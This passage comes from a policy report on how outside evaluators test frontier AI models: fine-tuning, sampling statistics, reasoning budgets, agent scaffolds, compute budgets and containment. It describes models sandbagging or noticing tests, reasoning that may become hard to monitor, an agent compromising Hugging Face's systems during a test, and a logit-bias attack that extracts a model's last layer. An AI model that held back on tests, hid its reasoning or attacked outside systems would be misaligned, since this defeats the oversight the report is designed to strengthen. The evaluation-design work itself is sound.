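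It said it left out those state programmes because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Leaving them out therefore depends heavily on the capability test. A test designed around a moderately resourced group can't show that a state would gain little from the stolen weights, because the tester has to consider what a state could do with them, including by fine-tuning.

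All these rules govern what developers do in their own tests. They don't give an outside evaluator the same model or the same permissions. (The EU Code also asks for elicitation that matches what misuse actors could realistically do.)

### Relying on powers that attackers lack

Barnett and Thiergart explain how a safety case can depend on security without appearing to. For an evaluation to rule out misuse, the evaluators have to be better than the attackers at finding the model's dangerous abilities. Giving them a model without safety training, and permission to fine-tune it, is a good way to achieve this. The argument then goes:

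1. The evaluators had a helpful-only model and could fine-tune it, and they still couldn't get dangerous help from it.
2. Attackers have only the public product, so they are worse placed than the evaluators.
3. So attackers can't get dangerous help from it either.

The second step of this argument is about who has the weights, rather than what the model can do. If somebody steals them, the thief can do whatever the evaluators could and probably has more time, so the evaluators' failure shows only that one team failed.

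If the evaluators get dangerous help from the model, it has that ability however well the developer guards the weights. Only a reassuring result depends on the weights being secure. Leaving out fine-tuning would not help, because the test would then be even weaker evidence about what a thief could do and would give a smaller safety margin against other attackers.

Barnett and Thiergart also separate misuse from the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own. For misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people could get the model to do. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no person had managed to draw out, and it wouldn't have to steal its own weights first. A test that stands in for a human attacker doesn't measure this second risk, however many resources the tester has.

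### Is the fine-tuned score the only safe bound?

Some people would set policy by the highest score anyone can get with fine-tuning and no safeguards. Developers can misjudge their attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, lists "overconfidence in adversary limitations" among the common flaws that outside reviewers find in safety arguments. The theft of weights also can't be undone, so a developer who planned for weak attackers and then lost the weights to a strong one couldn't correct the mistake.

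A fine-tuned model's score, like any other test score, isn't an upper limit on what the model can do. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of a model's abilities. Fine-tuning only makes them less likely to miss one.

Others object that this approach bases policy on an attacker who may not exist. The attacker would have to steal the weights, have the engineers and hardware to retrain them, want to cause a catastrophe, and still need the model's help to do it. If each of these four conditions had a 30% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of all four would be less than 1%. But they aren't independent. A state that can steal the weights can probably retrain them too, which makes the combination more likely, but such a state is also less likely to need the model's help.

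The objection is strong for tests of whether a model can help novices, since the people who could steal and retrain a frontier model are mostly not novices. Its one major weakness is that a thief might publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware could then fine-tune the model and offer the result to people who have none. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a few employees capable of theft didn't much affect the risk from amateurs, but it seems to have overlooked that this holds only if a thief keeps the weights private.

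A better rule than either side's is to test for the strongest attacker that the developer doesn't claim its security can stop, as long as that attacker would gain something from the model. If the developer claims SL3 and sells no fine-tuning, a helpful-only model and good scaffolds are enough to test how much the model helps novices, with some supervised fine-tuning as a margin against better jailbreaks and leaks. For new weapons or automated cyberattacks, the same developer has to consider a state that has the weights. The developer can pay for months of reinforcement learning and still have only a lower bound on the model's ability, or it can assume the model has the ability and spend the money on security. The second choice is clearly better for a model like Astra, which has already shown the ability.

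## Sampling controls, token probabilities and reasoning budgets

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still ask it the same question a hundred times, or pay for a setting that lets it reason for longer. Evaluators need at least these abilities. They also benefit from access that few customers have, such as the token probabilities for each answer and the full text of the model's reasoning. Developers can grant all of this more easily than fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights.

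### Temperature and repeated tries

At each step, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The sampling procedure turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and as *T* approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Other settings restrict the choice, for example to the 40 most likely tokens.

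Developers choose these settings to suit customers. If the temperature is close to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. An evaluator who can't raise it may never see a working answer that would come up once in fifty tries at a higher temperature.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

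If *p* is 2%, the chance of seeing at least one success is 18% in ten tries and 87% in a hundred. Reaching 95% takes 149 tries. The formula also shows that a short run of failures proves little. After ten failures, a true success rate as high as 26% is still consistent with the results at the 95% confidence level. After a hundred failures, the limit is 3%. A rate limit that holds an evaluator to ten tries per question therefore seriously weakens a test.

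The formula applies to one question at a time. An average score of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance on every question, in which case a hundred tries at each would solve most of them. Or the model could always solve one question in fifty and never the rest, in which case extra tries would not raise the score. The evaluator has to sample each question several times to tell which is the case.

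Someone also has to recognise which answer works. This is easy with an exploit, which either runs or doesn't, but a novice with a hundred laboratory protocols usually can't tell which one is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AISI, let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they weren't.

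Even 9.3 points is a generous estimate, because the team gave credit if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most of the tests, especially in medicine, where models replaced good answers with worse ones. Scores that count any success in *k* tries are therefore better for measuring hacking than biology.

### How noisy a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The uncertainty in the average score over *n* questions then has two parts:

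Var(average) = (Var(*x*) + E[σ²]) / *n*

Here *x* is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, so Var(*x*) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for that model. The other part, E[σ²], is the average variance due to chance in a single answer. Adding questions reduces both parts, while answering each question *K* times divides E[σ²] by *K* and leaves Var(*x*) unchanged.

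Suppose the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(*x*) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so random variation between answers to the same question makes up two thirds of the total variance. On a test of 100 questions with one answer each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Sampling four answers per question reduces it to 3.5 points, and no number of repeats can bring it below 2.9.

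Log-probabilities eliminate sampling noise if the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The evaluator scores each question by the probability that the model gives to the correct letter, instead of sampling an answer. In this example, the gain in precision is the same as from tripling the number of questions, which matters when experts have to write each one. Prefilling the response with "The answer is" helps too, because the next token will then almost certainly be a letter.

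Evaluators can also use log-probabilities to measure chances that are too small to estimate by sampling. The log-probabilities of an answer's tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. A total of −14, in natural logarithms, means the model would write exactly that text about once in 1.2 million tries. The chance of getting any working answer may be much higher, because other wordings could also work.

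Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the luck from a model's answers, although this takes less computation than repeating each question. On a true/false test where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, zero temperature makes it always answer correctly the questions it would usually get right, and always fail the others. This removes the luck but triples Var(*x*), the variance of those chances across questions, to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and repeats no longer reduce it. The change can also bias the score. If the chances run evenly from one third to 1, the true average is 67%, but the score at zero temperature is 75%.

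Once a model reasons before answering, log-probabilities help much less. The reasoning *r* is itself a random sample, so the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = Σᵣ P(*r*) × P(correct | *r*)

The log-probability of the final letter shows only how likely that letter was after the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose the reasoning goes well 60% of the time and leaves the model 99% sure of the right letter, and otherwise leaves it only 1% sure. Using the final log-probability then removes only about 4% of the sampling variance, because nearly all of it comes from the reasoning. Miller recommends repeated sampling for tests where the model reasons before answering. Since the leading models now perform best when they reason at length, log-probabilities are mainly useful for quick tests of knowledge.

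### Longer thinking

Developers usually let users set the reasoning budget by choosing from a few named levels of effort. With an open model, researchers can control it exactly through budget forcing, which *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) describes. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the software inserts a marker that ends it, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer at once. If the model stops too early, the software inserts "Wait," and the model continues. Budget forcing requires prefilling, so an evaluator who can't prefill has to use the developer's levels.

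Prefilling also lets an evaluator sample many continuations of a promising piece of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this kind of search from reasoning for longer in a single attempt, and from sampling many complete answers and choosing between them. A score "at a million tokens" could come from any of these methods, so two such scores are hard to compare unless the evaluators say which one they used.

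The best public evidence that larger budgets matter in a dangerous field comes from hacking. McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models from April 2025 to April 2026 on 71 hacking puzzles, which the models attempted in long agent runs with tools. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

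For single answers without tools, the results vary a lot by subject. The AISI team gave six models far larger budgets than usual:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised scores by 11.9 points on average. The gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't, and it differed widely between models.
- On the hard version of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

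Each call to a model could use at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. The 11.9 points are therefore better evidence of the effect of letting a model return to a question than of the effect of very long reasoning in a single call.

In biology and chemistry the evidence is less direct. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google, in its safety review of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning mode released in August 2025, found that it might have reached an early-warning threshold for giving significant help to poorly resourced people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the ability came from the extra thinking. SecureBio, an outside tester, ran an unreleased model at a thinking level called "xhigh",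 and it beat every other model they had tried on a virology test. A high setting is right for a worst-case test, but results from one setting can't show whether a higher one would raise the score further. The flat result on HealthBench is a reason not to assume that biology follows the same pattern as hacking.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns and that performance eventually plateaus, for models from every period it examines. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times more compute when the model runs. This is consistent with AISI's results, because the plateau can come later for newer models. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, the two oldest models AISI tested levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving, so a reasoning budget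 that is ample for an older model may be too small for a newer one.

AISI's team has a simple way to check whether a test stopped too soon. If *y*(*B*) is the score at the largest budget *B*, the remaining slope is

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here *g* is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the team calls growth weak when *g* is below 1. If the last doubling took a score from 40 to 42, *g* is 6.6, and the evaluator should report 42 as a score that is still rising. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does something similar for the company's own tests, plotting results across levels of reasoning effort where OpenAI would once have given a single score.

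The right reasoning effort depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* measures capabilities at maximum effort. It measures safety behaviour, such as handling disallowed requests, at the lowest level each model uses in deployment, because most usage is at that level. This is a fair way to describe ordinary use, but an attacker will pick the level at which the model refuses least, so someone testing safeguards needs to try them all.

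### Reading the reasoning

Identical wrong answers can have different causes. The model's reasoning often shows the cause of each and suggests what to try next.

| Cause | What the raw reasoning may contain | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Doubts about whether to help, then a vague or partial answer | The same question on a helpful-only model |
| Sandbagging | The right answer, followed by a decision to give another; a plan to do less than its best | Fine-tuning on a few correct answers |
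| Test awareness | A remark that the task looks like an evaluation | A more realistic version of the task |
| Inability | A serious attempt that gets stuck or relies on a false fact | More tries, a larger budget, a search tool |

A summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text. A remark about not trying too hard, like the two from the helpful-only Mythos 5, might be ten words out of several thousand, and a summary of the main steps could easily leave it out.

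Evaluators should ask for raw reasoning explicitly, because people disagree about which level of access includes it. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues group it with logits under grey-box access, the next level up. An evaluator who is promised "black-box access" could therefore get either the full text of the reasoning or a summary.

If a model writes in its reasoning that it is holding back, that is a strong reason to distrust the score, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the score is reliable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though much of the evidence again comes from adversarial tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company saw no sign of the model hiding its thoughts in ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI infers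 from this that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

This is somewhat reassuring for long cyber tasks, where a model has to write a lot to make progress. It is less reassuring for multiple-choice biology tests, where fine-tuning is the better check, because a model that already knows the answer can pick a wrong letter without writing down why.

According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These signs also need careful interpretation, because a model can notice that it is being tested and still do its best. Evaluators can get some idea of how test awareness affects scores by running the same task many times and comparing samples that mention a test with those that don't. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

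Future models may also write less of their reasoning in words. Forkast quotes a warning from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that scaling up "opaque recurrence" (repeated internal computation that leaves no readable text) could destroy this kind of monitoring. Records of a model's actions are a partial backup, and Astra's actions alone were easier to monitor than Sol's.

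### A version that stays the same

Evaluators need to be able to test the same version again, to check a surprising result and to let others check it. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares the new models with recent snapshots of older ones and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those previously published. OpenAI knows which snapshots it used, but an outsider who repeats a test on a changing product can't tell whether a different score comes from new weights, new safeguards or chance.

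Charnock and colleagues point out that stable access also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs, because others can repeat them. An evaluator can check with little effort whether access has stayed stable by recording log-probabilities for a few dozen harmless prompts and comparing them with later values. Small differences may come from the hardware, but a large shift means something has changed.

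### What the outputs give away

Developers object that log-probabilities and reasoning text can leak trade secrets and help competitors copy a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that the concern about log-probabilities is justified. A model's last layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*, by a matrix *W* to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

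*z* = *W* *g*(prompt)

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h*, the model's width, is usually a few thousand. However many prompts an attacker tries, the resulting lists of logits can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists can count these directions to learn the width. The same calculation recovers *W* itself, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

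No commercial service that the team knew of showed users all the logits. But OpenAI's showed the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and also let users add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens likelier. Adding a large bias *B* to token *i* pushes it into the top five, next to a reference token *R*. If *y* is the log-probability that the service reports, then

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

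Each query reveals four logits this way, and the attacker works through the whole vocabulary. For under $20, the team extracted the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. They had OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the widths.

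The attack does leak a trade secret, but it recovers only one layer, which is far short of stealing the model. The team saw no obvious way to extend it to the other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that one.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. Hiding log-probabilities is not enough, because an attacker can still work out the logits by adjusting the logit bias and watching which token comes out. The best version of this attack takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities are visible. But all of the team's attacks on commercial services relied on logit bias, which is of little use to an evaluator scoring multiple-choice questions. A developer can therefore switch off logit bias for evaluators and show them the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, which nearly always include all the options in a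 four-option question. The developer may also have to limit the range of temperatures and related settings, which Carlini and colleagues suspect could leak logits.

Two other defences are better suited to evaluators than to the public. Adding random noise to the logits can make a model less useful to customers, but if the developer adds noise only to the reported log-probabilities, most of it will average out over an evaluator's few hundred questions. Members of the public can easily evade a cap on queries per prompt by opening many accounts, but the cap should work well for a few named evaluators with one account each.

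Reasoning text is harder to protect. A competitor can train its own model on another model's outputs (distillation), and full reasoning is more useful for this than answers alone. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying. They rate the risk of model theft from query access as medium. Their proposed controls include limiting access to the agreed tests, reviewing query patterns, setting rules for storing transcripts, and banning "distillation-style" logging by contract.

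A cap on the number of transcripts probably protects reasoning less well than it protects logits, because even a modest number of good worked solutions is useful for training. Reviewing queries also conflicts with evaluators' wish to keep their tests private. A developer could reduce this conflict by automatically checking the volume and timing of queries without reading them. It could also let evaluators read the full reasoning on the developer's servers and take away only labels and short extracts. These are enough to distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt, but not enough for another team to recheck the judgment.

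## Tools, scaffolds and computing budgets for agent tests

An evaluator who controls sampling can run a question-and-answer test, but testing a model as an agent also requires a scaffold. In the common ReAct design (short for "reason and act"), the scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command on a test machine, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

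A run can fail at any point in this loop. The model may not know how to exploit a flaw, the scaffold may cut off output containing a clue the model needed, or the run may hit its token limit just before the last step. The score therefore depends on the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and limits together.

### What an agent tester needs

| Item | What it is for | What can go wrong without it |
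|---|---|---|
| The developer's scaffold, or a description of it | Running the model in the set-up it works best in | The model fumbles with unfamiliar tools |
| Code execution | Writing programs, running them and fixing the errors | The model can only describe an attack |
| Network access | Reaching target machines and downloading software | Some tasks become impossible |
| Context management | Keeping a long run within the amount of text that the model can read at once | The run stops, or the model loses its early work |
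| Parallel agents | Making many attempts at once, or dividing up a job | The test takes too long, or misses what a team could do |
| High rate limits | Sending enough tokens per minute | The evaluator cuts the number of runs |
| Engineering support | Fixing faults in the interface to an unreleased model | Faults look like failures of the model |
| Credits | Paying for the tokens | The evaluator sets the limits too low |

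Context management matters because the model processes its whole history again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 steps, and the model has by then processed about 10 million in total. Many models can't process much more than 200,000 tokens at once. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold had the model replace its earlier steps with a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. This method, called compaction, lets a run continue for tens of millions of tokens.

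The same team compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them between several shorter, independent ones. Splitting helped most on questions answered without tools, and least on tasks where the agent changes a machine as it works. Hacking is that kind of task, so an evaluator who is short of tokens should probably favour long runs. The comparison did not cover teams of agents that divide up the work.

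### How much the set-up changes a score

The best measurements are of the effect of token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the longest task in its suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI also said that without the 2.5 million limit, success rates were too high to calculate a length. But the limit clearly holds models back. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

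AISI saw the same effect on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

The token limit also affects how fast the models seem to be improving. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the length of task the models could complete doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, task length would grow about 5 times and 17 times in six months. A government that planned its cyber defences around the lower figure could badly underestimate the models' progress.

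AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cites METR results suggesting that the gains from larger computing budgets may not continue for all software engineering tasks. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit.

The evidence on scaffolds is thinner. A new scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting buffer overflows, but that model is much older. METR changed both its tasks and the infrastructure that runs them, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes a relatively small share of the resulting changes in scores to the infrastructure. AISI couldn't separate the effect of its scaffold from that of the models. Swapping one competent scaffold for another probably matters less than it used to, but a scaffold without compaction still can't support the longest runs.

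### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate. This task length, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

METR's previous tasks could not have measured this. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It models the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

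*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate *h* well, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually fails. In one of METR's fits for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 4.5 times the 80% horizon. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if it has the same shape for a model with a 27-hour horizon, that model would fail four times in five on tasks of 27 × 4.5, or about 120 hours. That is three weeks of full-time work for a person.

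METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. Three successful attempts at each of 20 tasks that take 27 hours would require 1,620 hours of human work, most of a working year for one person, before any model is run. The evaluator can reuse the tasks for later models, but not for long at the current pace of AI progress.

Token use is harder to predict. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise with the time it takes a human, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. It also says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions. These findings don't quite agree, because going from one hour to a 40-hour week would multiply the tokens by between 13 and 40, which turns 3 million into 40 to 120 million, not billions. Estimates for very long tasks could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It seems wise to plan for the higher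 figure, since one model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

Some new tasks also need people to grade them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the results, none of which the researchers found useful. An evaluator can't speed up this kind of grading by buying more computing power.

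### A worked budget

The computing cost of an agent test is

tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

METR's suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, of which 66 were very short. Running each of the other 162 six times would take 972 runs, close to the roughly 1,000 that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes for a typical evaluation. AISI's most expensive runs with a 50-million-token limit cost just under $60 each in March 2026, or about $1.20 per million tokens if they used the whole limit. The newest models may cost more, which would raise the totals in proportion.

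| Test | Tasks × runs | Tokens per run | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main suite, low limit | 162 × 6 | 2.5 million | 2.4 billion | $2,900 |
| Main suite, high limit | 162 × 6 | 50 million | 48.6 billion | $58,300 |
| Two simulated networks | 2 × 10 | 100 million | 2 billion | $2,400 |
| Tasks lasting a week or more | 20 × 6 | 1 billion | 120 billion | $144,000 |

These costs assume that every run uses its full allowance. AISI's average run cost only about $10, which would bring the second row below $10,000. But an evaluator who tests both the helpful-only and the deployed model, each in two scaffolds, has to multiply these costs by four.

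Ten runs per model is already few, so cutting runs is a poor way to save money. On The Last Ones, a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals are 26 to 88% and 7 to 65%, respectively, so the results don't establish which model is better.

Calendar time can be a bigger constraint than money. To process 48.6 billion tokens in a day, an evaluator needs a rate limit of about 34 million tokens per minute. At 2 million per minute, the same test takes 17 days. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

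A higher rate limit doesn't shorten a single long run, because each step depends on the one before. An agent that re-reads 100,000 tokens at each step and takes a step every 20 seconds uses 18 million tokens an hour. At that rate, a billion tokens takes 56 hours, and if the test machine crashes near the end, the evaluator may lose more than two days of work.

METR says its 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory but typically take at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure often crashes, tasks need fixing, and staff have to check whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review each one. If it flags one run in ten and two people each spend half an hour on every flagged run, the review adds 100 hours of work.

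Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. METR's ordinary process would not have fitted into that time. The EU Code's 20 business days allow one full round of testing and perhaps some follow-up, if the tasks are ready and the rate limits are high from the first day.

### When a filter stops a long run

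A safety filter that rarely interrupts short tasks can interrupt most long ones. If a filter stops one step in 1,000, a 30-step puzzle finishes without interruption 97% of the time. A 1,000-step run, the limit in the security company Irregular's joint study with AISI, does so 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). If every interruption ends the run, a model that would have succeeded in 60% of these longer runs succeeds in 22%.

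Real interruptions are less evenly spread. They presumably cluster around steps such as writing an exploit, so the filter would stop the model from finishing some tasks and never interrupt others. The evaluator would then record the model as good at exploring networks and very bad at attacking them, even though only the exploring was tested fairly.

In pass-or-fail scoring, an interrupted run looks like a lack of skill unless someone reads the transcript. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a check of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use as well as real failures by the models. Long runs produce a lot to read, which is another reason to use an API that reports each blocked request.

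An evaluator who identifies the blocked runs still lacks their results. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a call to the model timed out. This works well for random faults, but not for a filter that blocks the same exploit every time. Leaving out the blocked runs would bias the score towards milder tasks. For long cyber tests, the evaluator needs the developer to switch the filters off.

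### The product's scaffold or the best one

Evaluators disagree about how much effort to put into a scaffold. AISI uses a simple one to track cyber progress so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues also used simple methods, because they wanted a lower bound that others could reproduce. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, either its own or a developer's product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

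One reason to use the product's scaffold is that every customer, including malicious ones, already has it. Another is that the developer may have trained the model to work in it. But a commercial scaffold might require a person's approval before each risky command, or lack tools that a hacker would want. A serious attacker would fix both problems, so a tester who didn't would be measuring the product's limits rather than what that attacker could do with the model.

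An evaluator can keep looking for a better scaffold indefinitely, and tuning it on the test tasks can inflate the score, because the scaffold may do well only on those tasks. The AI Security Institute and METR both avoid this by tuning on a separate set of practice tasks.

For a dangerous capability test, the best compromise is to try both the product's scaffold and a purpose-built one on practice tasks, then run the better one on the real test. The evaluator should say how long the tuning took, because a day of tuning is a poor approximation of what a criminal group could do in several months. For a propensity test, the evaluator should use the same scaffold and weights that customers or staff use.

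### Developers' objections

Computing cost is the weakest of the developers' objections, at least for now. A $58,000 test is a trivial expense for a company that trains frontier models. Billion-token runs, repeated for several evaluators and several model versions, would be a more serious demand, especially when computing capacity is short.

Theft of free credits can go unnoticed. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that attackers stole a key from METR in March 2026 and used it to run public models. They consumed ten times as much as the high-limit test in the worked budget. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, and nobody noticed for weeks. A developer who grants high limits should require a spending cap for each key and an alert when use departs from the plan.

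Staff time is a fair concern, because the engineers who understand an unreleased model are usually busy preparing to release it. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. This should also save the evaluators time. METR has to set up access controls and debug new interface behaviour for each unreleased model, and an engineer who knows the system could presumably answer questions in minutes that might take METR a day to work out.

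Longer tests can also delay a launch. Evaluators can do much of their preparation on an earlier checkpoint, but they can't rely on its scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of AISI's simulated networks. It would be sensible to do the set-up and tuning on the early version and repeat the main tests on the final one. Starting with quick automated tests, as AISI does, also helps limit delays, because only models that give cause for concern go on to the longest tests, which take several weeks.

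The secrecy of scaffolds is harder to assess from outside. Developers do guard what they know about using their models well. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That study covered research inside the company, but the same worry would apply to scaffolds for outside tests. METR still saw the evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk, which suggests that a developer could let an evaluator run tasks through an internal scaffold without handing over the code. To interpret failures, the evaluator would need to know which tools the scaffold provides, when it compacts the history and what makes it stop.

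### Keeping the agent contained

The most serious objection is that a capable hacking agent, running without its usual filters, might attack real systems. OpenAI's agents have already done this, compromising Hugging Face's systems during one of the company's own tests. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed that incident and wider patterns of agent risk at a September hearing. An outside evaluator with a smaller security team could plausibly do worse at preventing such attacks.

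Most cyber tests don't need the open internet. A simulated company network gives the agent machines to attack, and the evaluator can copy any software the agent might need onto a local server. The test machines should refuse all outside connections by default. If a task needs a website, the evaluator can route that traffic through a separate machine that allows only listed addresses. But if a listed site accepts uploads, the agent could still use it to send data out.

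The agent should also have access to nothing worth stealing. The scaffold can call the model from outside the test machine, so the agent never sees the API key used to pay for tokens. Any passwords inside the test should be fakes that work nowhere else. Since the agent may be better at hacking than the people who built the test, a separate team should try to break out of the test environment before the agent runs in it, ideally with help from another capable model.

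Isolation makes some tests less realistic. If an agent can't reach the internet, evaluators can't see whether it would find a useful paper, rent a server or deceive a real person, and the agent may realise that it is being tested. Evaluators can simulate some of these things, but doing so is expensive. For a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, that expense is easier to justify than allowing open network access with the filters off.

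A live monitor provides some protection if the isolation fails, because it can watch for connections to unexpected addresses and pause the run until a person has reviewed it. Unlike a product's filter, it shouldn't react to an exploit aimed at a permitted target, because the evaluator wants to measure such exploits. The evaluator also has to record each pause, since a run stopped by the monitor is no better evidence of the model's ability than one stopped by a filter.

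## The security objection and the ways to meet it

A sealed test network protects other organisations from the model, but it doesn't stop people from stealing or misusing it. A helpful-only version of a leading model is a ready-made tool for an attacker. Each organisation with access adds staff who might abuse the model, logins that attackers might steal and files that staff might leave in the wrong place.

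Developers can object that an evaluator with twenty staff can't defend itself as well as OpenAI or Google can, so a capable attacker would try the evaluator first. If the evaluator works for several developers, one break-in could expose all of their unprotected models. The evaluator's files are also worth stealing, because they record which dangerous tasks a model can do and which tricks get past its safeguards. A leak would harm the public, and admitting one more evaluator may only slightly improve the estimate of a risk that the developer has already measured.

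Supporters of outside testing accept part of this objection. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* warns that a badly designed legal duty to admit evaluators could significantly compromise model security. Charnock and colleagues concede that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.

### Four different harms

The objection covers several harms, which need different kinds of access and call for different protections.

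| Harm | What the attacker gets | What makes it possible | Can the developer stop it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model, to run and retrain | A copy outside the developer's servers, or a route to the copy inside | No |
| Misuse through a stolen login | Answers from the unprotected model | Any evaluator account, however limited | Yes, by closing the account |
| Leaked findings | Jailbreaks, training data that removes refusals, dangerous answers | The evaluator's own files | Only some of the jailbreaks |
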